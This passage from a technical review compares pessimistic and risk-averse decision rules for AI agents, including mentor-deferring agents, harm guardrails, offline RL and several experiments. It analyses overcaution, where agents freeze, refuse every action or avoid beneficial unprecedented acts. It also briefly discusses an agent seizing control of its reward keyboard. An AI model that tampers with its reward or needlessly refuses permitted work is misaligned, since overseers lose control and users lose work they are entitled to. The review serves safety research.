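where Z is a random positive number. If X is 0.7, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 10%. It always defers if Y is 0, which means that every plan is worthless in at least one of the kept models.

The performance theorem has two parts. With probability 1, the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and the agent's own plan becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's policy:

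lim inf [V(agent) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0

Both values start from the agent's current situation, so if the agent has already fallen into a trap, the theorem compares it with a mentor who takes over inside the trap. Cohen and Hutter explain that no stronger guarantee about total losses is possible in general environments, because any untested action might be a trap. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to catch up with the mentor.

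Under the safety theorem, if β is high enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent will never cause an event E unless the mentor has caused it first. This holds for any E that isn't too complex to compute. The designer needs only a limit on how hard E is for a computer to recognise, not a definition of E.

### Why the agent respects precedent

The proof uses a hypothetical model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of the agent's beliefs in them does not change.

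The agent's belief in the true model can fall through misleading data, but only so far. The probability that it ever drops below a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. The same limit applies to the twin until E happens. If the twin's belief stays above 1 − β, the agent has to keep it, because the other models' beliefs don't add up to β. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E without precedent is therefore at most

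(1 − β) / b₀(twin)

where b₀(twin) is the agent's starting belief in the twin. If that belief is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, 1 − β can be no more than one in 100 million. Complex events need a β still closer to 1, because their twins usually start with less belief. A period in which the mentor takes every action can help by raising the agent's belief in the true model before it acts alone.

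Fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can each have more than 1 − β of the agent's belief, so at β = 0.99 the proof covers fewer than 100 events at a time. But a single event can be broad. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen's forum post about the agent, uses the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

The post also points out that the theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to E later is an event too, but it may be much harder to compute, and the theorem might not cover it.

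Pessimism can also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose one model bases reward on whether the operators are satisfied and another on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. The models make the same predictions as long as the operators press the keys honestly. Seizing the keyboard would earn a high reward under the second model but not under the first, so a pessimistic agent that keeps both has little reason to try. Cohen and Hutter make this argument only informally and ask for a more rigorous one.

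### What the agent gives up

All these results assume that the true model is on the agent's list, and the safety theorem also requires the list to contain a twin of the true model for each event the theorem covers. Cohen and Hutter can make the first assumption nearly harmless by including every computable model, but the agent then becomes intractable. An agent with ten learned neural networks as its models is practical, but its list probably contains neither the true model nor its twins, so the proof doesn't apply.

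The theorem treats harmful and beneficial events alike. An agent that won't cause an unprecedented disaster may also refuse to cure a disease unless the mentor has done it before. The theorem also doesn't protect against a disaster that the mentor causes or has already caused.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the idea for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on Cohen's post, thought people underrated the idea that AI systems could avoid existential catastrophe just by not doing extreme things in new situations. But he doubted that a method with no information about human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen had already conceded in the post that at a clearly safe level of β, the agent might never become much better than a human.

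Cohen and Hutter give some reasons for more optimism about how well a pessimistic agent can perform. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time whatever the value of β, so even a very pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor. They also expect an agent with a β of 0.99 to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and they suspect that people miss such patterns very often. This is plausible for business forecasts or medical records, but it is a much weaker reason for optimism about an agent with the β of 0.99999999 used in the calculation above.

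### Bounding the probability of harm

Pessimism restricts an agent less if it applies only to estimates of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a guardrail that rejects any proposed action whose probability of harm could be too high. They compare the candidate models to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. If the committee votes, the majority can outvote that expert. Using the highest estimate of harm on the committee is safe but may give an implausible expert too much influence, so the guardrail also accounts for how plausible each expert is.

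The simpler result assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Let h(m) be the probability of harm from an action under model m, and let m̃ be the model with the highest b(m) · h(m). After enough data, the true model m* satisfies

h(m*) ≤ h(m̃)

The proof relies on the true model having the highest belief once there is enough data. Any model with less belief but a higher product of belief and harm must therefore predict more harm than the true model does. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, so an operator cannot tell when the protection begins.

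An agent's own choices affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues again rank the models by belief. They keep a model if its belief is at least a fraction α of the combined belief in that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting belief in the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h(m*) ≤ max h(m), over all kept models m

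at every moment and for every proposed action. The reason is the same limit on bad luck as in Cohen and Hutter's proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, belief in the true model never falls below δ times its starting value, so the agent always keeps it.

Suppose harm in the ten-model example means ending with a negative value. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005, so the guardrail keeps all ten models. It rejects B, which is certain to cause harm under the tenth model, and so prevents the loss of 40. The agent then chooses between A and C by their averages and picks C. Applying the worst-case rule to everything would also prevent the loss, but it would pick A, which has a lower average.

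A test by Bengio and colleagues showed how much the cut-off matters. The agent chose among ten slot machines, each with a random subset of ten features. Some features paid 1 and the others nothing, but the agent didn't know which, so it had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories to consider. Rewards also contained random noise, and a reward above a set threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. The agent therefore had to seek high rewards while staying below the threshold. Each game lasted up to 25 rounds, with 10,000 games per setting.

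The guardrail rejected few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail allows almost nothing.

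At the start, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories, and one far-fetched theory is enough to block most actions. A typical machine has about five features, and the explosion threshold is about 4. Under the theory that every feature adds reward, such a machine explodes more often than not. If the guardrail rejects every machine, the game ends without an explosion, so the agent always has a safe way to stop.

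Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. As Bengio and colleagues note, an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, has a 93% chance of dying. In the test, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths at a 10% limit. An operator has to account for the number of actions when setting the limit.

### How one model can freeze an agent

If we add to the ten-model example an eleventh model in which every action loses 100, the minimum for A, B and C becomes −100, and the worst-case rule can no longer rank them. The expectation rule ranks them as before, because the new model contributes the same amount to each average. If the new model has a probability of 1%, CVaR at 0.5 is about 7.8 for A, 5.7 for B and 10.1 for C, so C still ranks highest.

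An agent does nothing only if its designer has told it to do nothing in a tie, or if a guardrail rejects every action. If it breaks ties at random, it picks B a third of the time, which the worst-case rule was meant to prevent. If the new model instead predicts a loss of 99 for C and 100 for the others, the agent picks C for that reason alone, whatever the other ten models predict.

The designer can exclude the disaster model by choosing a low enough cut-off β. If the model has a probability of 1%, a β of 0.95 excludes it and a β of 0.995 keeps it. But Cohen and Hutter's proof requires the agent to keep improbable models that predict disaster, because the twins are such models. A cut-off based only on probability cannot separate a model that gives a useful warning from one that predicts an absurd disaster when both have the same probability and fit the data equally well.

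In some cases, the mentor's help lets the agent start acting again. Suppose the agent keeps a model in which any action after noon tomorrow brings zero reward forever. At noon every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor acts and an ordinary reward arrives, which refutes the model. An agent that stopped instead of asking would never get this evidence, so it would never start again. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount, which ensures that the agent has to defer for this reason only finitely many times.

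If a model predicts disaster only after an action that the mentor never takes, no observation refutes the model, and the agent may avoid that action forever. Cohen and Hutter intended this protection, but if the action was safe, the agent misses whatever benefit it would have brought.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe Scientist AI, a system that assesses risk differently. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements are true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains. If acting raises that probability by too much, the system withholds its answer and can switch to a safe fallback.

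Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining removes the effect of harm that would happen either way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that harm will follow whatever the system does, and otherwise a 0.1% chance that the action causes harm. The total probability of harm is about 1.1% if the system acts and 1% if it abstains. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% would reject the action, but acting raises the odds of harm by only about 10%, so a limit on the relative increase can allow it.

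The new guardrail also uses the Predictor's estimate of the average over beliefs rather than the most alarming plausible theory. Averaging avoids the search for such a theory, which the earlier paper had listed as an open problem. But it also loses the protection for cases where a theory with a low probability is the correct one. If a theory with 1% of the belief implies that an action is certain to cause harm, it adds only one percentage point to the estimated probability of harm.

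The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. As an illustration, if one Predictor in a million is dangerous and training increases the share at most a hundredfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R and C should both be small because a dangerous Predictor would need many coordinated errors and there is no direct reason for training to select for them, but it gives no measured values for either.

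The guarantee is relative to what the data and starting beliefs imply, which may be wrong. The paper doesn't cover misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or honest mistakes from missing data. An agent with an honest Predictor therefore still has to decide how much weight to give improbable harms.

### How often an agent has to ask

Cohen and Hutter's mentor makes caution workable, but their theorem does not bound the number of requests for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies that number without requiring the agent to have beliefs over world models. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. Its score is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the scores is the probability of getting through all T rounds without one. Regret is the mentor's product minus the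 agent's.

Their first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and the agent learns nothing about one region from advice in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 regions, and the agent asks for advice 1,000 times. It then has no advice in at least 9,000 regions and guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Even if only one wrong guess in 40,000 causes a catastrophe on average, the agent has less than one chance in 10,000 of surviving.

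The second theorem is positive but requires two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and advice must carry over to similar situations. The agent follows its best guess about the mentor's policy unless the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. In that case it asks. If n numbers describe each situation, the expected results grow or shrink with T roughly as

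regret ∝ T^(−1/(2n+1))

requests ∝ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

apart from logarithms and constants. Over a million rounds with n = 1, these formulas give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 requests, or one every ten rounds. With n = 10, they give a regret of about 0.5 and about 720,000 requests. The constants could change these numbers considerably, but the guarantee clearly gets much weaker as situations become more complex. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same test of familiarity to environments in which actions can have permanent effects.

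Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes systems have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding applications where no such person exists. That is reasonable for a surgical robot with a doctor beside it, but such a mentor is harder to find for an agent that does things no human understands. The theorems are of little use for those tasks.

### Optimism when mistakes are recoverable

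Most theorems about learning by trial and error support optimism rather than pessimism. An optimistic agent chooses the action with the highest plausible value. If the action turns out well, the agent benefits, and if not, it learns something and moves on.

The ten-model example shows why this works. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds and can observe each result. An agent that follows the worst-case rule picks A every time and earns 1,000. It never learns which model is true, because A pays the same under all of them. An optimist tries B first. Under nine of the models, it earns 20 every round, for a total of 2,000. Under the tenth, it loses 40 once, switches to A and finishes with 950, which is 50 less than the worst-case agent earns.

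Now suppose that B's bad result makes the agent lose 40 in every later round. If the tenth model is true, an optimist finishes at −4,000, which is 5,000 behind the cautious agent. Plaut and colleagues explain that standard guarantees exclude such cases by assuming that no action has irreversible effects or that the environment resets. These guarantees usually show that the average loss per round goes to zero, which is not enough if a single loss can be fatal.

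An agent that follows the expectation rule and plans ahead can also choose to explore without a bonus for unfamiliar actions, but it needs beliefs good enough to estimate what it would learn.

### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from existing records, such as hospital data, cannot test an optimistic guess before adopting a policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analysed a method that plans backwards as usual but subtracts a penalty, Γ, from the estimated value of each action in each state. The penalty is large where data are scarce. An optimistic learner would add the same quantity as a bonus.

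If every estimate is within Γ of what it is meant to estimate, the value that the learned policy loses compared with the best policy is at most

2 · Σ E*[Γ(s, a)], summed over the steps of the task

where E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would produce. The loss therefore depends on how well the records cover the best policy. Gaps elsewhere don't matter, even though the agent does not know in advance which policy is best.

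For a single choice, the chosen action is worth at least its estimate minus its penalty. This lower bound is at least as high as the best action's, because the agent chose the action with the highest lower bound. The best action's lower bound is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by no more than twice the best action's penalty.

Without a penalty for uncertainty, the agent can choose a treatment just because its average is high by chance, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose one treatment is worth 0.8 and has 10,000 trials, while ten others are worthless and have one trial each. The noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1. A worthless treatment has the highest raw average about 91% of the time. If the agent subtracts three standard errors from each average, it picks a worthless treatment less than once in 1,000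 times.

Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Their upper and lower bounds on the loss differ only by a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. If the records cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs.

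### Three rules with the same worst case

A rule can be nearly the best possible in the worst case without being better than its rivals. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared three rules for choosing one of k options from fixed data. Option i has nᵢ observations, and the agent picks the option with the highest

average + α/√nᵢ

The rule is optimistic when α is positive and pessimistic when α is negative. When α is zero, the agent picks the option with the highest average. The true values lie between 0 and 1, and regret is the expected difference in value between the best option and the one chosen.

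No rule can guarantee a worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations for the least-tested option. For every α from −B to B, where B is the usual margin of error, the worst-case regret is at most

12 · √(log(k/δ) / n_min)

where δ is a small number that the theorem sets from the data. The two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, so optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all nearly optimal by this measure. In the hardest problems, the agent knows too little about an important option, and none of the three rules can supply the missing data.

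The rules behave differently when the data cover some options well and others poorly.

| Rule | Does well when the data thoroughly cover |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | at least one good option |
| Neutral | a good option and every option worse than it |
| Optimistic | every option worse than some good one |

The pessimistic rule has the easiest condition to meet. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. The pessimistic rule then has a better regret bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two options, one of them well tested, the figure is at least 50%. In simulations, the pessimistic rule also had lower actual regret in nearly all cases as the number of options grew. The optimistic rule did better when the data included almost nothing about the good options and plenty about the bad ones.

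Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem. Any rule that does very well when the first of two options is better, because it favours that option, does much worse when the two swap places.

Pessimism does beat the neutral and optimistic rules under another criterion, which divides regret by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of observations. For the other two rules, it can exceed any such bound. Under this criterion, an agent has to do well when the data contain good evidence about the best option, but can do worse when they don't. This seems a sensible standard for data on competent people's decisions, where the best option usually appears often, but much less so for data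 that consist mostly of failures.

The neutral rule in these theorems uses raw averages, whereas an expectation rule with a sensible prior would shrink them toward the prior mean. In the treatment example, if the agent knows beforehand that treatments are typically worth about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a treatment tried only once would need a result of almost 10 before the agent preferred it to the one worth 0.8. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when the agent has no prior it can trust.

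## Experiments with agents that plan from an uncertain world model

An agent has the least reason to trust its prior when it meets something absent from its training. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tested this case in a grid world called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer writes a reward function while thinking of maps with only targets, grass and dirt. The robot then gets a map with lava, which it ought to avoid. The reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives straight through it.

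### Why uncertainty alone does not avoid the lava

The alternative robot treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the true reward of a route is w · φ, where φ counts the terrain the route crosses and w holds a weight for each type. It also assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour on the training maps:

P(written function | w) ∝ exp(c · w · φ̃)

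Here φ̃ is the average terrain count that the written function produces in training, and a higher c means that the robot assumes the designer is more skilled. Bayes' rule then gives a belief over w.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the formula does not depend on lava's weight. The robot's belief about that weight therefore never changes. If it considers every weight from −10 to 10 equally likely, the average is zero. Only this average matters under the expectation rule, because the reward is linear in the weights. The robot thus treats lava as neither good nor bad and crosses it whenever that saves time.

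Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning, and their robot went around the lava. It also avoided the lava in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and had to work from raw observations. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings for some squares. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors detected.

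*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to make the plan cautious. The robot can maximise the worst-case reward of each square or of each whole route, or it can compare squares with a reference point. Taking the worst case for each square is the most pessimistic option, because a different candidate reward function can be the worst one on each square. The robot then prepares for a combination that no single candidate allows, as with the ten closed bridges in the section on planning. A reference point helps because the robot can learn from the training maps which routes are better than others, but not the overall level of reward. Without one, a candidate that gives everything a low reward could determine the worst case.

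The unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland was always bad. The robot would have had the same belief about a harmless new surface and avoided it too, so the experiment shows the benefit of caution but doesn't measure what the robot loses by avoiding safe terrain.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that repeatedly chooses between two arms, like those of slot machines. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the arms differ only in these probabilities. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability also sometimes loses 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull and runs of 100 pulls.

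The worst-case agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky. It learns by the infra-Bayesian update. The Bayesian agents start with a probability for a risky world and use the expectation rule in one of two ways. The greedy version picks the arm with the highest average value. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing one model at random from its belief and acting as if it were true. The baseline for regret is an agent that knows the true world.

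| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Worst-case | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
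| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average. The worst-case agent's median regret there equals one such pull, while the greedy agent with the wrong prior has a median regret equal to about 63 pulls. An agent that pulled the trapped arm 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the observed 65%. The greedy agent with the wrong prior apparently kept pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe corrected its beliefs.

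In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the worst-case agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It avoided the better arm and so never collected the evidence that the arm was safe.

The size of the gap in risky worlds depends on the priors, and Aryal and colleagues tested only the extremes of 1% and 99%. If the agent believes with probability q that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3, so the greedy agent avoids the trap whenever q is above 4%. An agent that started at 10% when 99% of the worlds were risky would have been badly wrong, yet it would have acted much like the worst-case agent. A tail-weighted agent, which they did not include, could also have avoided the trap despite the bad prior. CVaR at level a multiplies a belief of 1% by 1/a, which gives more than 4% whenever a is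 below 0.25.

The medians give a rough idea of when the worst-case rule is worth its cost. Suppose a share r of worlds is risky, and the greedy agent keeps its 1% prior whatever r is. The two agents break even when

609.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 9.6r + 39.6(1 − r)

which gives r of about 6%. This is an illustration and not a result of the experiment, since medians are not averages and each set of runs mixed a few worlds of the other type. It still suggests that with losses this lopsided, the worst-case rule pays off against a complacent prior even when most worlds are safe. Against a Bayesian agent that knew r, it would have little or no advantage at any share, because that agent would itself turn cautious above 4%.

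The result of another test in the same paper depends even more on the choice of prior. One arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the other's lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and either may change at every step. The worst-case agent always takes the second arm and loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the best choice, while a Bayesian agent that always takes the first can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one extreme combination of reward probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

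### A short cut with no crashes on record

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, studied an agent that has no prior and too little data, unlike the Bayesian agent in the trap bandit, which had a bad prior. The agent has to drive a car to a goal on a small map. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it crash. The detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The agent loses 1 point per step and 8 points for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 points for reaching the goal. The average score is 20.4 on the short route and 14 on the detour.

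The car plans from fixed records and cannot experiment. The records contain 1,000 crash-free visits to every ordinary cell but only k visits to each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents over 150 random sets of records, with 1,000 drives for each:

- The first maximises average reward and takes the observed crash frequencies as the true probabilities.
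- The second also trusts the frequencies but maximises CVaR at 0.1, so it is averse to chance.
- The third applies the same CVaR objective to a credal set. For each cell, the set contains every crash probability that explains the records at least 15% as well as the best-fitting one.

The first agent crashed in about 27% of drives. The second took the short route as long as no crash was on record, because CVaR gives no weight to an outcome with an observed frequency of zero. This is common, since eight visits to a hazard cell have a 43% chance of producing no crash. The third agent never crashed. Its credal set still allows a crash probability of up to 85% after one crash-free visit and up to 21% after eight.

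The third agent earned 14 per drive instead of 20.4, however many records it had. With 50 visits to each hazard cell, it knows the crash probability fairly well, so it takes the detour because it is averse to chance. If the penalty of 8 correctly reflects how bad a crash is, the short route is better, and the agent gives up almost a third of the achievable reward. If people consider a crash much worse than that, the designer could raise the penalty instead of making the agent averse to chance. With a penalty of about 32, an agent that knew the odds and maximised the average reward would also prefer the detour. Rigter argues that passengers and regulators would want to know that a car avoids catastrophe even in unlikely situations, even if it drives somewhat more slowly. That argument favours either aversion to chance or a larger penalty over maximising the average of the original reward.

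The comparison also lacks an agent that averages over possible crash probabilities, weighted by its beliefs. Suppose such an agent initially considers every crash probability equally likely. After k crash-free visits to a cell, it estimates the crash probability there as 1/(k + 2), or 1/3 after one visit. It would take the detour until it had about four crash-free visits to each hazard cell, then switch to the short route. So part of the credal agent's advantage at very low k comes from avoiding the mistake of treating an absence of crashes as proof of safety, and an ordinary prior also prevents that mistake.

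The credal agent needs a lot of data on the safe route. With 1,000 visits to each of the detour's 25 intermediate cells, its uncertainty about those cells adds up to a worst-case crash probability of 4.6%. With 100 visits to each, the figure would be about 38%, and the agent would have trouble telling the detour from a dangerous road.

On a larger map, caution reduced the average reward much less. The short route crossed twelve hazard cells, with a total crash probability of 13.5%, and averaged a reward of 169.4, against 164 for the detour. The agent that was averse only to chance took the short route until it had 67 records per hazard cell, and became reliably safe only at 167. The credal agent was safe from the first record and gave up about 3% of the average reward.

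Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital that must send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis costs 20, far more than any precaution, and one group of sepsis patients hardly appears in the training data. Choosing by average cost from a single learned model gave a mean cost of 1.63 and an average of 10.2 over the worst tenth of cases. The credal method raised the mean to 1.97 but lowered the worst-tenth average to 6.7. Applying the same cautious rule to a cruder credal set, built from the disagreement of ten networks, also lowered the worst-tenth average but roughly tripled the mean cost, because it admitted nearly everyone. With 30 training cases from the rare group instead of 6, the two credal sets performed about equally well. How much caution raised the mean cost therefore depended heavily on how well the credal set matched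 the cases where the model was unreliable.

### Caution about luck and caution about the model

An older driving experiment separates the effects of the two kinds of caution. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. Each agent contained four networks trained on different parts of its data, so their disagreement represented epistemic uncertainty. The designers could apply one distortion function to chance within each network and another to the belief across networks.

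| Agent with four networks | Average value | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to neither | 26.6 | 617 |
| Averse to chance only | 26.8 | 646 |
| Averse to chance and model uncertainty | 27.4 | 341 |

These are averages over 20 training runs. Aversion to chance alone did not reduce crashes, but adding aversion to model uncertainty nearly halved them. The standard errors are large, about 100 crashes for the first agent and 44 for the third, but the difference well exceeds them. The most cautious agent also had the highest average value, so caution did not appear to reduce value here. This is less surprising because, as Eriksson and colleagues explain, the reward in this simulator already penalises unsafe driving.

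*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* applied CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty at once in two small planning problems and found a clear drawback. In the first problem, a gambler starts with 10 and has six chances to bet on a game with an unknown probability of winning. In the second, a car crosses a town with unknown traffic and earns 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The experimenters ran 2,000 episodes of each problem, drawing the true model from the agent's own prior every time.

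| Problem | Rule | Average | Worst fifth | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Expectation | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR at 0.2 | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Betting | CVaR at 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Expectation | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Driving | CVaR at 0.2 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Driving | CVaR at 0.03 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

In the betting game, the most cautious agent essentially refuses to bet. It keeps its 10 and gives up five-sixths of the average winnings, even though its chance of winning each bet is 91% on average under the prior. In the driving problem, moderate caution lowers the average score by about 12 points and raises the score in the worst 3% of trips by 13. Greater caution lowers the average by another 9 points and raises the score in the worst trips by less than 5.

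Some of this reduction in the average came from the planning method, not the risk attitude. In the driving problem, a different algorithm for CVaR at 0.2 reached an average of 49.7, almost the same as the expectation rule, and still raised the worst fifth from 21.5 to 24.7. It therefore gave about half of the protection with almost no reduction in the average. But that algorithm was unreliable on other problems, so a designer could not simply have adopted it.

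The betting game also shows that averaging models before planning can make an agent underestimate the chance of a long losing streak. One agent was averse to chance but replaced its belief with a single average game that it would win 91% of the time. In that game, the chance of losing six bets in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, which puts much of its weight on games that are almost always won or almost always lost, it is about 1.9%. Even with CVaR at 0.03 as its target, the agent bet, and it ended with nothing in the worst 3% of episodes.

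These planning problems had to be small, because the most exact method took more than two hours on the betting game and could not handle the driving problem. Because the true model was drawn from the agent's prior, the agent's beliefs were also as good as they could be, which favours every rule that uses them.

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) moved to larger problems in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. They trained several models on the data and let the agent practise in simulations drawn from all of them, with bad next states made more likely. Where data are scarce, the models disagree, so the simulated results vary widely and the agent learns to avoid those situations.

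If the value of the next state follows a normal curve, CVaR at 0.1 is

average − 1.755 · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where σ_A measures chance within each model and σ_E measures disagreement between models. With σ_A at 3 and σ_E at 4, the deduction is 8.8. Enough data to end the disagreement would reduce it to 5.3. The formula treats luck and ignorance as interchangeable.

In a one-step demonstration, maximising the average led to an action outside the data, where the models happened to predict high rewards. Maximising CVaR led to an action inside the data, with less random results than the in-data action with the best average. In larger tests without randomness, the method performed strongly against the leading alternatives, and in random environments it beat earlier risk-averse methods on the objectives those methods optimise. These results support the theorems on pessimism with fixed data in practice.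 Aversion to model disagreement was enough to keep the agent near its data, without a separate rule for imitating past behaviour.

### Accepting a revision only when the gain exceeds the error

Language-model agents can use a simpler form of caution, in which they act on a world model's advice only if the predicted benefit is larger than the model's likely error. *Dual-Frontier* tested this on three benchmarks of tool use, BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven, in which an agent must call the right function with the right arguments. The agent first produces a call. A learned world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposes a revision and predicts its effect. The agent accepts the revision only if

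S − B − ξ > 0

S is the predicted gain, averaged over repeated evaluations. The term ξ allows for noise in that average, and B is a bound on the world model's error. The experimenters set B by comparing predicted and actual gains on 20% of the requests, and tested the rule on the rest. This amounts to a worst-case rule over a limited range of errors, in which the agent keeps its original call by default.

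The table gives percentages averaged over the three benchmarks, first for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and then for one based on Qwen3-8B. Selective risk measures how much reliability the accepted revisions lose compared with the original calls.

| Rule | Task success | Revisions accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 63.5 / 74.0 | 0 / 0 | none |
| Always revise | 50.8 / 50.7 | 100 / 100 | 78.9 / 86.3 |
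| Revise if repeated outputs agree | 80.1 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 80.3 | 67.7 / 78.2 |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6 / 92.0 | 57.6 / 57.5 | 28.2 / 18.2 |

Accepting every revision with a positive predicted gain, which is close to the expectation rule, gave success rates of 84.6% and 85.8%. On these figures, the two deductions for error raise the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points.

However, the reported figures conflict with the paper's statement that every rule chose between the same original calls and the same revisions. With the Llama agent on BFCL v4, always revising succeeds on 22.5% of requests, and Dual-Frontier keeps the original call on 44.4%. Even if every call it kept was correct and it accepted every correct revision, its success rate could not exceed 66.9% (44.4% + 22.5%), but the paper reports 78.1%. The Qwen results have the same problem. Either the rules did not share the same revisions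 or some of the numbers are wrong. Until someone resolves this, the benchmark results are weak evidence for Dual-Frontier.

The paper's smaller simulations, which don't depend on those tables, use worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the experimenters can calculate the true effect of every decision. Across 11,520 decisions, accepting every change with a positive predicted gain did harm in 5.1% of cases. Requiring the gain to exceed the error bound reduced this to 0.3%, and the agent still gained on average.

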